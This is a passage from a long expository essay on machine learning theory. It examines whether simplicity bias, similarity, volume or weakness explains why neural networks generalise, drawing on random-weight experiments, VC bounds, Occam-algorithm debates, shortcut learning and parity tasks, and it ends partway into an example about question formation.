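In networks with tanh, simplicity bias weakens when the standard deviation of the starting weights rises from 1 to 8. The network then enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as frequent as the average function, but this was too little to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit of complexity doubled the number of functions but divided the frequency of each by only 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Functions with 100 more bits of complexity would then, taken together, be 2²⁰ times as likely to turn up, or about a million times.

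Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of examples. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker simplicity bias generalised much worse. Over 1,000 random starts, they typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias most often learned a simpler one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance, like the oatmeal taster who started with equal priors.

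The researchers also tried to use the random networks to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random examples. With 64 examples, this is 61% for a function wrong on one input in 128, but only 0.1% for one wrong on a tenth of them. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by this chance, averaged over the five most accurate functions found there. The calculation predicted the main trends in the complexity of trained networks' functions, for both kinds of network and for several numbers of examples. This is good evidence about selection, because the bias in the calculation comes from untrained networks.

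They found a similar pattern with 1,000 handwritten digits and with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution or adding layers led to more errors on new pictures. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the stronger simplicity bias helped less. They couldn't repeat the full prediction because these tasks have too many possible functions. They limit their claim to why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why one reasonably good network does better than another.

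Either simplicity or similarity could explain the loss of accuracy in this experiment, however. Mingard and colleagues found the same bias in kernel methods derived from neural networks, and a calculation with one of these methods closely matched the results of training their small networks. In a chaotic network, small differences between inputs become large, so correcting the network's answer to one input has little predictable effect on its answers to similar ones. The preprint of the same work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), proves that in the fully chaotic limit all functions are equally likely, which makes the outputs for different inputs independent. Wider starting weights therefore weaken both the preference for simple functions and the tendency to treat similar inputs alike.

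### The volume hypothesis

Gradient descent changes weights step by step instead of drawing them at random, so the frequencies in these experiments matter only if training tends to find the functions that random draws produce most often. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and a function that many settings compute fills a large region of this space. According to the *volume hypothesis*, training tends to find such functions because it is more likely to end up in a larger region.

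*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the name "volume hypothesis" to a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues, who argued that among the parameter settings that fit all the training examples, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise badly. If so, gradient descent contributes little to trained networks' ability to generalise.

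Two tests of this claim had disagreed. In 2024 Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until a network fitted its examples, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. In 2026 Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics, and found that in many of their models the settings that fitted the examples typically generalised as well as trained networks, or better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first test had used at most 32 examples and the second many more.

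They therefore compared training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures, using networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. Drawing weights at random until a network fit 600 pictures would take far too long, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from physics, which still took up to 645 hours per run. It moves through the possible settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time, and counts how often it reaches each combination of training and test accuracy. The more often it has reached a combination, the less likely it is to return to it. The counts are used to estimate how many settings produce each combination.

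For the basic network design, the percentages of new pictures that random and trained networks labelled correctly were as follows:

| Training pictures | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

"Random" means the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training picture. Random networks do far better than the 10% expected by chance, so the design alone contributes a lot to accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent shrinks with more pictures, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that this reconciles the two earlier tests.

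Their other results are less regular. They tried three designs on both sets of pictures, and in all six cases the gap narrowed between 30 and 300 pictures. But when they trained the networks on small batches of pictures, as most people do, the gap widened slightly between 300 and 600 pictures in three of the six cases. At 600 pictures, trained networks were still ahead in every case, by 5 to 14 percentage points. So volume explains part of what training achieves in these networks, but it is unclear whether it would explain the rest with more data. The weights in these networks also take only two values, while those in networks in ordinary use can take many more.

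Pakman and colleagues also criticise the hypothesis that good solutions fill most of the space, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the right answers to unseen cases, which the training examples do not determine. The hypothesis has no definite meaning until we specify those answers. Once we do, it means little more than that a random solution is usually good, which is what we wanted to explain. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which we can define without the right answers. If the simple functions that fit the examples fill most of the space and the target is simple, then good solutions fill most of it.

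The charge seems fair against volume as an explanation of accuracy. The claim that training finds the functions that fill more of the space is different, because it is about which functions training selects and could be false. With 30 pictures it was largely false, since gradient descent reached settings that generalised far better than the typical setting that fits the pictures.

### Weights, formulas and polynomials

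Compression scores suit a string of 128 answers, but researchers have also linked simplicity to the size of a network's weights. Musat's formula for the smallest total weight of a looped transformer that computes a given function is K/log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The proof uses the fact that a program can describe a network with m nonzero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂m bits each. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of its zero and nonzero weights.

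For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest allowed size. Musat's own method of storing the bits would use about 375,000, so the limit may be a poor guide even for long programs.

Musat then asked whether random weights favour short programs in looped networks, and obtained a partial negative result. As networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none of them has a small total weight or almost none ever gives an output. The theorem therefore does not extend the random-weights experiments to looped networks, although both connect neural networks with short descriptions.

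Mingard links a network's weights to logical formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form is a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₅)". He proves that these formulas correspond one to one with networks in a simple family, so that the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest total weight. Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas, and penalising large weights during training strengthens this bias. Musat points out that the correspondence covers two-layer networks whose weights can take only three values.

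This measure can differ sharply from description length. Parity, for example, outputs "yes" if an odd number of inputs are 1. A very short program can compute it for any number of inputs, but in disjunctive normal form, parity on seven inputs needs 64 clauses, each mentioning all seven inputs, because no clause can cover two "yes" cases without also covering a "no" case. Mingard finds that these networks cannot learn functions that need long formulas, and separately discusses why the networks generalise badly on parity.

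Gray's rule for rows of 0s and 1s was parity on three inputs. The correct formula has four clauses, but one that wrongly gives 0 for 111 has only three. A learner that preferred short formulas would therefore make the same mistake as one that relied on similarity between inputs. Mingard's proof doesn't cover transformers like Gray's, but the example shows how much a prediction from simplicity depends on the measure of simplicity used.

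Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a measure that works for much larger networks. They gradually blend one picture into another, record how the network's output changes, and fit a polynomial to the curve. The polynomial's *effective degree* is the sum of its terms' degrees, each multiplied by the size of the term's coefficient. For example, a curve with a coefficient of 1 at degree 1 and 0.1 at degree 5 has an effective degree of (1 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.5, although its ordinary degree is 5. The effective degree is higher when the output swings up and down than when it changes steadily.

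Their theorem shows that if one polynomial has a higher ordinary degree than another, it will also have a higher average degree along enough random lines. This justifies measuring degree along lines, but the evidence linking degree to accuracy is experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, in 27 different ways on CIFAR-10. Across these versions, effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. The correlation was also positive for versions of CLIP, a larger network that matches pictures with captions, after further training on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

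The researchers picked the best-performing variant of each measure they compared, so the correlation of 0.94 is probably somewhat too high. But they also penalised effective degree during training, which improved generalisation on both pictures and text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed effective degree directly.

### Where the bias comes from and when it is unhelpful

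In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the components of untrained networks to see which ones produce the simplicity bias. They measured a function's complexity by compression, by polynomial degree and by the frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, and the three measures agreed closely. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the weights or the number of layers grew. The number of units in each layer made no difference.

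Other common components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered it, while multiplying internal signals by one another, as attention layers do, raised it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, and it was practically useless as a learner. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from the designs people have settled on, not from neural networks as such.

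In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a bias other than simplicity works better. An algorithm designed an activation function for each task by adjusting the heights of about 50 points on the function's graph. It repeatedly trained a new network with the current function, tested the network on held-back examples, and moved the points to reduce the error.

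The new activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for sorting small pictures into classes. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smoother function already in wide use. The new functions clearly helped when the same networks had to give the class as a number on a scale, such as 7.2 for a picture of a 7. On this task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

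The researchers also used 16 tabular datasets, on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. A small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The new activation functions closed the gap with decision trees, although simple functions still worked better on some datasets. On addition with numbers that wrap round at 27, networks with the new functions learned about ten times as fast as those with ReLU. Over 22 tasks of this kind, a single shared activation function reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

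An activation function designed for a task has an unfair advantage over ReLU, because the search for it used data from that task. But functions designed for image classification had the same advantage and barely outperformed ReLU, so the advantage can't explain all of the improvement on other tasks. The results are good evidence that the bias of ReLU networks suits some tasks much better than others.

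Teney and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against simplicity in general, because they measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls between examples. Addition with wrap-around is complex on this measure because the answer keeps dropping back to 0, yet a short program can do it. The activation functions that helped with this task were wave-like, which makes repeating patterns easy to represent. A learner that preferred short programs in a language with a remainder operation might also find the task easy. The measure also doesn't fully account for accuracy, since networks with different activation functions had the same complexity but different accuracies on photographs of house numbers.

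These experiments used small networks with few layers, and there is less evidence for language models. In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changing the transformers' components changes that complexity. But a language model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to list its answer to each one, so nobody can repeat the 128-input experiment in full. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to those already present in random networks.

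## Whether simplicity explains a generalisation or only renames it

Any hypothesis a learner prefers has a short description in some code. If a prior gives a hypothesis probability P, we can design a code that describes that hypothesis in −log₂P bits, rounded up. Hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1000 get codewords of 1, 2 and 10 bits. Because the probabilities add up to no more than 1, codewords of these lengths can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another.

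Such a code can make even a preference for long rules look like a preference for short ones. Suppose a machine has a list of a hundred rules in English and always adopts the longest one that fits its examples. If we give the longest rule a probability of 1/2, the next longest 1/4, and so on, the code words are 0, 10, 110 and so on, and the longest English rule has the shortest code word. The machine then always adopts the rule with the shortest code word among those that fit.

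Sterkenburg points out that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. The claim that a learner prefers simple hypotheses therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the code used to measure that length.

Similarity has the same problem, because we can turn any rule into a similarity measure. If the oatmeal taster has liked some of her five bowls and disliked others, then each of the eight possible sets of verdicts on the other three follows from some measure. So we could not have predicted those verdicts from knowing only that she judged by similarity.

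### Three requirements on an explanation

A bias explains a choice only if we define the measure of simplicity or similarity independently of the choices we want to explain, the measure predicts those choices in advance, and changing the bias changes the choice.

The code for long-winded rules shows why we need independence, since we built it from the machine's own preferences. But we can't choose one notation permanently. Harman and Kulkarni (2003) observe in *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix* that a notation limited to polynomials would need infinitely many terms to state a rule about sines, and that science regularly introduces new concepts. A researcher may therefore adopt a new notation, as long as she doesn't adjust it to fit the results it is supposed to explain.

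An independent measure can still fail to predict anything, as counting free parameters does when the choice is between addition and quaddition.

The last requirement is needed because a measure can predict choices without producing them. Suppose a machine tries rules in alphabetical order. It reaches "add 2" before "add 2 up to 1000, then 4", because a phrase comes before any longer phrase that begins with it. Length therefore correctly predicts the machine's choice between "add 2" and any rule that extends it in this way. If the shorter rule is renamed "repeatedly add 2", it is still shorter, but the machine now reaches the other rule first and writes 1004 after 1000, because alphabetical order determines its choice, not length.

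For small networks, the random-weights experiments of Mingard and colleagues meet the first two requirements but not the third, because changing the starting weights altered both the preference for simple functions and the treatment of similar inputs.

### What classical learning theory proves

A bias that explains why a learner chose a hypothesis may not explain why the hypothesis is accurate. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that researchers explaining accuracy have quietly switched from one kind of simplicity to another. Classical theory has theorems that connect accuracy with the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses. Recent accounts of neural networks appeal instead to the simplicity of single hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that kind.

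The theorems concern the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a hypothesis's error rate on the training examples and its true error rate on new cases from the same source. The size of the gap depends on the *capacity* of the class, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

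Suppose we classify mangoes as good or bad by drawing a straight line through a chart of their colour and softness. If three mangoes don't lie in a straight line on the chart, we can produce all 2³ = 8 possible labellings by drawing different lines. No four mangoes allow all 16, so the capacity of this class is 3. In the oatmeal example, the six rules that depend on one feature have a capacity of 2, and the full set of 256 rules has a capacity of 8.

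Capacity is different from the number of parameters. The curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their capacity is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which we can produce any pattern of positive and negative values by choosing α.

The central theorem, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, assumes that the training examples and new cases are independent draws from one source. A class has finite capacity if and only if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of examples m that makes the following true whatever the source:

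with probability at least 1 − δ, |training error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε for every h in the class.

This property is called *uniform convergence* because the bound holds for all the hypotheses at once. A learner can then pick the one that fits best and trust its training error.

For a finite class of hypotheses, the generalisation guarantee can be calculated from the number of hypotheses, regardless of what they state, as in the bound for empirical risk minimisation. A class of a million convoluted rules has the same guarantee as a class of a million short ones.

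A small gap doesn't ensure a low true error, since every hypothesis in the class may be bad. A learner can guard against this by considering larger and larger classes and penalising capacity, so that it accepts a worse fit in exchange for a simpler class. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that neither keeping the class simple nor trading fit for simplicity assumes that the world is simple.

### Networks that fit their examples perfectly

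Large neural networks follow neither piece of advice and still generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the pictures in a standard collection. Popular networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, although the labels had no pattern to learn. With the real labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and did well on new ones.

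The networks made almost no errors on the training pictures even when the labels were random. So training is not confined to a small, simple class of the functions a network could compute. If it were, the gap between training and test error would have been small with random labels too, and the networks would have made many training errors. Turning off the usual penalties on complexity made the networks only slightly less accurate on the real labels.

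Many functions fit the examples perfectly, but training produces only one of them. In a linear model we can work out which one. Suppose a learner predicts postage as w₁ × weight + w₂ × length, and its only example is a parcel of 1 kilogram and 2 metres that cost €5 to post. If w₁ and w₂ start at zero, gradient descent changes them in proportion to the inputs, 1 and 2, and ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The sum of their squares is 5, the smallest for any pair that fits. The pair w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 also fits, but its squares add up to 10.

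Researchers describe this preference for small weights, or for smooth functions in other models, as a preference for simplicity. The mathematician Mikhail Belkin calls choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Larger networks can then do better because they can represent more functions, including simpler ones that still fit the data.

But the smallest weights depend on how we describe the parcels. With length in metres, the learner predicts €5 for a new parcel of 3 kilograms and 1 metre. If we record length in centimetres, the first parcel's inputs become 1 and 200, and training ends with w₁ ≈ 0.0001 and w₂ ≈ 0.025. These are again the smallest weights that fit, but the prediction is now €2.50. A preference for small weights gives no reason to choose metres over centimetres. For this reason, Sterkenburg and colleagues count the choice of language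 as part of the inductive bias.

A defender of simplicity might point to a bound that does mention the length of a single hypothesis, one version of which Wilson discusses. Fix a code before seeing m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of L bits then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 6 percentage points for a hypothesis of 100 bits and 59 points for one of 10,000 bits. The bound falls short of the missing theorem because it holds for every code fixed in advance, including one that favours long-winded rules. It gives a strong guarantee only if some hypothesis with a short word in our code fits the data, and we can't use the bound to predict which code will have one.

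Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that more refined bounds, which give useful guarantees for some real networks, rely on an assumption about the problem. These bounds are tight only when the hypotheses that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Their argument seems right, so calling a bias "simplicity" adds nothing to the case for its accuracy.

### Few hypotheses or simple ones

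Computer scientists had earlier offered an apparent proof of Occam's razor. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth defined an *Occam algorithm*. Given m examples of a rule ℓ bits long, it quickly finds a hypothesis that fits them all and has at most ℓᶜmᵅ bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. They proved that any such algorithm will probably find a nearly correct hypothesis from a manageable number of examples.

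The proof works by counting. A bad hypothesis is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, and there are relatively few short hypotheses, so probably none of the bad short ones will fit.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives an example in which the learner considers only a few rules, but very long ones. In an ordered list of all possible rules, the learner considers only those whose place is p to the power pᵖ, where p is a prime number no larger than the number of examples. For p = 2 the place is 16, for p = 3 it is about 7.6 trillion, and for p = 5 it has 2,185 digits. With 100 examples there are 25 such rules. The chance that any of them has an error rate of 10% or more and still fits all 100 examples is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.07%. This bound is low because there are only 25 rules, even though nearly all of them are enormously long.

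Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, used the same fact against the 1987 argument. He described an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers as many hypotheses as an Occam algorithm but draws them from the most complex ones. It needs no more examples, so if the original theorem were a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, his result would be an equally good reason to prefer complex ones.

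In a preprint, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that this algorithm is not well defined. A rule's length depends on how we write it, and we can make any rule longer by adding "and 0 = 0", so there may be no longest version to start from. They also ask what guarantees that the true rule is among the algorithm's candidates. A learner that begins with the shortest rules and gradually allows longer ones will eventually reach the true rule. Herrmann instead assumes that the hypotheses are similar enough for one of the candidates to fit.

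An anti-Occam learner without that assumption would have to consider every rule above a certain length, which is nearly all of them. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million different cases, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about a million. The counting proof would require about 7 million examples, more than the number of different cases, to bring the error rate below 10%.

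Shalizi thinks that Herrmann's algorithms are well defined but, like Occam algorithms, depend on the representation. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's conclusion that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler hypotheses more likely to be true, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. They defend description length as a convenient way to organise a search when we know little about the answer, because it has a lowest value to start from. They accept that another quantity with a lowest value could serve the same purpose.

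### Weakness as a rival to shortness

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that the weakness of a hypothesis predicts generalisation better than its shortness. He treats a hypothesis as a set of basic claims. Its length is the number of claims in the set, and its *weakness* is the number of statements in the language that include all of them. "All things are blue crabs" is short, but too specific to be weak.

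In one of his examples, the language allows six full descriptions of a situation. The claim z appears in two of them, and the claims j and k appear together in four. The hypotheses "z" and "j and k" both fit the task. A learner that prefers shorter hypotheses picks "z", while one that prefers weaker ones picks "j and k".

Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples has the best chance of fitting a larger task that contains them. A hypothesis that allows k decisions beyond the examples is correct for 2ᵏ of the possible additions to the task, so each further decision doubles that number.

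He compared the two preferences on binary arithmetic, with four bits of input and four of output. He gave a program some of the 16 correct lines, and it built the weakest hypothesis and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each kind of hypothesis recovered all 16 lines.

| Lines seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
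|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 27 | 13 | 16 | 8 |
| 14 | 68 | 24 | 46 | 21 |

The weakest hypothesis did clearly better with 14 lines, where the margins of error for addition were about 10 points either way. With 6 lines of addition, there was no real difference.

Bennett's result is narrower than his title suggests. By the triviality argument, weak hypotheses are also the shortest in a code that gives them short codewords, so he has compared weakness with shortness only within one language. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. His proof weights every task equally, which needs defending as much as it did in Wolpert's theorems, and tests on two familiar arithmetic operations can't provide that defence.

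Weakness also favours larger sets, whereas Tenenbaum's size principle favours smaller ones. Which preference works better depends on how the examples arise, and this probably explains the difference. People in the number game saw only numbers that the program accepts, so only the size principle counted against a set that was too large. In Bennett's task, each example also rules out wrong answers, because a sum has only one correct result.

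### Data that suit the bias

If no theorem connects the simplicity of a single hypothesis with its accuracy, something about the data may connect them. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the bold idea that the whole world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but that they want to explain this success.

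The simplicity of a dataset may come partly from the people who made it. They decide what to record, how to classify it and which records to put together, and these choices may unintentionally create simple patterns. This seems less plausible for text on the internet, most of which people wrote for reasons other than making a dataset.

A third option is to explain generalisation for one kind of data at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have special statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels and regularities that recur across scales, and that deep networks are good at finding them. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a retreat from a general principle of simplicity, which it is, but the narrower claim is much easier to test.

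Keinath-Esmail and Louis give a broader version of this defence. The data people care about usually have a lot of structure, which makes them compressible. Networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, so they do well on such data, although they do no better than chance when averaged over all possible functions. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that the main question is why the data we care about are so simple.

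We can quantify the advantage with the proof for Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose random weights produce a certain function of seven yes-or-no inputs with probability 2⁻²⁰. A learner that starts with these probabilities and predicts all 128 answers one by one will lose at most 20 bits in total, whereas guessing loses 128. For a function with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the guaranteed limit is 128 bits, which is no better than guessing.

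This defence avoids the triviality argument if we measure the data with a compressor we chose without looking at the network's successes. It also fits the random-label experiment. Random labels almost never compress, and the networks that memorised them couldn't predict new ones.

But data can be compressible in a way that doesn't suit the learner. A very short program computes parity, yet networks generalise badly on it. Sterkenburg makes a related criticism of attempts to link the random-weights results to Solomonoff's theory. The networks' preferences resemble those of one popular compression method, and he doubts that treating this method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity adds anything. He thinks researchers should find out which data suit this particular bias.

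Compressible examples don't guarantee a correct generalisation, because unseen cases may not continue the pattern. A record that every emerald so far was green compresses equally well whether emeralds found after 2050 will be green or blue.

A preference for simple functions can explain which function a learner adopts even if the data are not simple, provided that the preference meets the three requirements. Accuracy also depends on the target, so the same preference can explain why a network does well on a simple target and badly on a very complex one.

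## What networks learn when two rules fit the training data

Researchers can find out which of two rules a network learns by training it on examples that both rules fit equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules disagree. Since both rules fit the examples, the network's answers on the test cases show its inductive bias. In many experiments, one rule fits the training data slightly worse than the other, and researchers test whether the network uses the worse-fitting rule anyway.

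### Birds and backgrounds

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The best-known example comes from a set of bird photographs that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example.

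Suppose the training set has 1,000 birds of each kind, and 950 of each appear against their usual background. A network that uses only the background will label 95% of the pictures correctly, while one that uses the bird can label them all correctly. The two rules give different labels to a duck in a field. If the test pictures pair birds with backgrounds at random, the background rule is right only half the time.

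Similarity and simplicity can both explain why a network would use the background. The background fills most of the picture, so a duck in a field is more similar, pixel by pixel, to the landbirds than to the other waterbirds. A patch of blue is also presumably easier to describe than the shape of a duck.

Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises a 2020 study in which Harshay Shah and colleagues used an independent measure of a feature's simplicity. They counted the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Networks in the study sometimes relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when others predicted the label better. Paren notes that the simplicity measure is hard to apply outside artificial data.

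### The cost of a rule and the cost of its mistakes

Marty and colleagues try to predict how many training examples a network needs before it gives up a shortcut. They treat the network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. This description has to include the rule and whatever information is needed to correct the rule's predictions:

total cost = L(p) + N × (average of −log₂ p(y | x)).

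L(p) is the description length of the rule p, N is the number of examples, and p(y | x) is the probability the rule assigns to the correct label y for input x. The average is the log loss used earlier to score Solomonoff's predictor.

To test the idea, they coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to say whether each digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour was right 75% of the time. If the colour rule assigns probabilities to match, it needs 0.81 bits to encode each label. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,020.

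| Training pictures | Total cost of colour rule | Total cost of shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 bits | 1,020 bits |
| 1,000 | 831 bits | 1,020 bits |
| 2,000 | 1,643 bits | 1,020 bits |

The colour and shape rules need the same total number of bits at about 1,230 pictures, so the network should switch from colour to shape around there. If colour were right only 60% of the time, the colour rule would need 0.97 bits per label and the switch would come at about 1,030 pictures. The network should use a shortcut for longer when the shortcut is more reliable or the competing rule is harder to describe.

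To measure the real description lengths, Marty and colleagues trained fresh networks on larger and larger sets of pictures in which only one feature was informative, because they had shuffled the others. At each size they recorded how much worse the network predicted new labels than it did at the end of training, and they added up these differences. A rule is therefore simple, in their sense, if the network learns it from few examples.

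They then trained networks on pictures with all the features present. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. They counted a network as having switched when shuffling the shapes lowered accuracy more than shuffling the colours. Across all versions of the task, including some with a third feature, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. The networks switched gradually, probably because a network can use a bit of both features.

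This is one of the better tests of whether simplicity explains selection. The predicted switching points come from networks that learned one feature at a time, so they don't depend on the choices being explained. But Marty and colleagues changed the task, not the network's bias, so they didn't test the requirement that changing the bias should change the choice. They also used only small networks with two hidden layers, because each estimate of description length required training many networks from scratch.

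Similarity might predict the same switch. With ten training pictures, the closest one to a red 3 is probably a different digit in red. With thousands, it is probably another red 3, which has the right label. Marty and colleagues did not test a kernel method, so we don't know whether one would switch at the same point.

### When less data helps

The third feature was a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge of each picture. Marty and colleagues divided the pictures into two equal groups. Red meant "5 or more" in one group and "less than 5" in the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. No edge pattern appeared in both groups, so a network could get every label right by combining pattern and colour, but only if it memorised which group each of the 100 patterns belonged to (50 per group).

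The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so the shape rule was right only 85% of the time. The pattern rule therefore fits the training data better than the shape rule, but it takes far more bits to describe. It is also useless for pictures from a new group with unfamiliar patterns, whereas the shape rule still works.

The theory predicts that a network will use shape when it has a moderate amount of data and patterns when it has a lot. As predicted, the trained networks' reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined, and the switch to patterns came later when there were more patterns to memorise. Someone who wanted the network to work on new groups would have done better to stop collecting data earlier, or at least to collect it from more groups.

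So the same preference for cheap rules leads to a bad shortcut in the colour task and prevents one here.

### Parity with distractions

Paren's study covers a harder kind of rule and reaches a different conclusion about data. The input is a string of bits, about half of which affect the label, and the label indicates whether an odd number of those bits are 1. The network has to learn which bits these are. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, and 705,432 ways to choose 11 from 22.

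Naming one of these choices takes fewer than 20 bits, so description length again doesn't predict that the longer rules are much harder for networks to learn. Similarity between strings doesn't help either, because a 16-bit string has sixteen nearest neighbours, each differing from it by one bit, and eight of them have the opposite label.

Paren compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks made of successive layers of connected units. Both learned the 16-bit rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. They could have memorised the examples and answered at random on the other strings, so their bias favoured parity over memorisation. Like Gray's experiment with rows of 0s and 1s, this counts against similarity between raw inputs as a general account of how learners generalise.

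When Paren made the labels unreliable, transformers coped better than perceptrons, which tended to memorise the wrong labels. But perceptrons coped better when Paren made the strings longer, especially with more data.

When he gave networks two features, one of which was right 85% of the time, both designs learned to use the better feature once they had 80,000 examples. That fits Marty and colleagues' theory. He then made the task harder by combining five short features, each right 60% of the time, with a long one that was always right. A majority vote of the short features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both designs fitted nearly all the training labels but mostly failed to use the long feature when it had 10 bits or more, so they did badly on new cases.

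Paren then gave the networks new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible. The perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse than before. He concludes that a strong bias towards simple functions can stop a network from learning at all. The simple features predict too little, and the network doesn't find the complex one.

More data also hurt transformers on a single parity rule with perfectly reliable labels. These are their accuracies on an 18-bit rule after at most 10,000 training steps:

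| Training examples | Correct on training examples | Correct on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The network memorised the answers with the smallest set and learned nothing in the time available with the largest. When Paren allowed ten times as many steps for the 80,000 examples, the network got everything right. So the extra data slowed training but did not make the rule unlearnable.

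In Marty and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more data led the network to a rule that fitted better but generalised poorly. Their formula has no term for training time, so it can't predict Paren's result, which he calls surprising. He also explained the failures by simplicity bias partly after the fact, although earlier work had led him to expect transformers to struggle with complex features. A network that is only slow to find long parity rules would behave much like one that prefers short ones. The comparison between designs is also confounded, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used a different learning rate.

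### Word order or grammatical structure

Language offers a natural example of two rules that give the same results on most of the evidence. To turn "The boy can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves (a word-order rule) or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves (a structural rule). For "The boy who is smiling can swim", the word-order rule gives "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", while the structural rule gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?"

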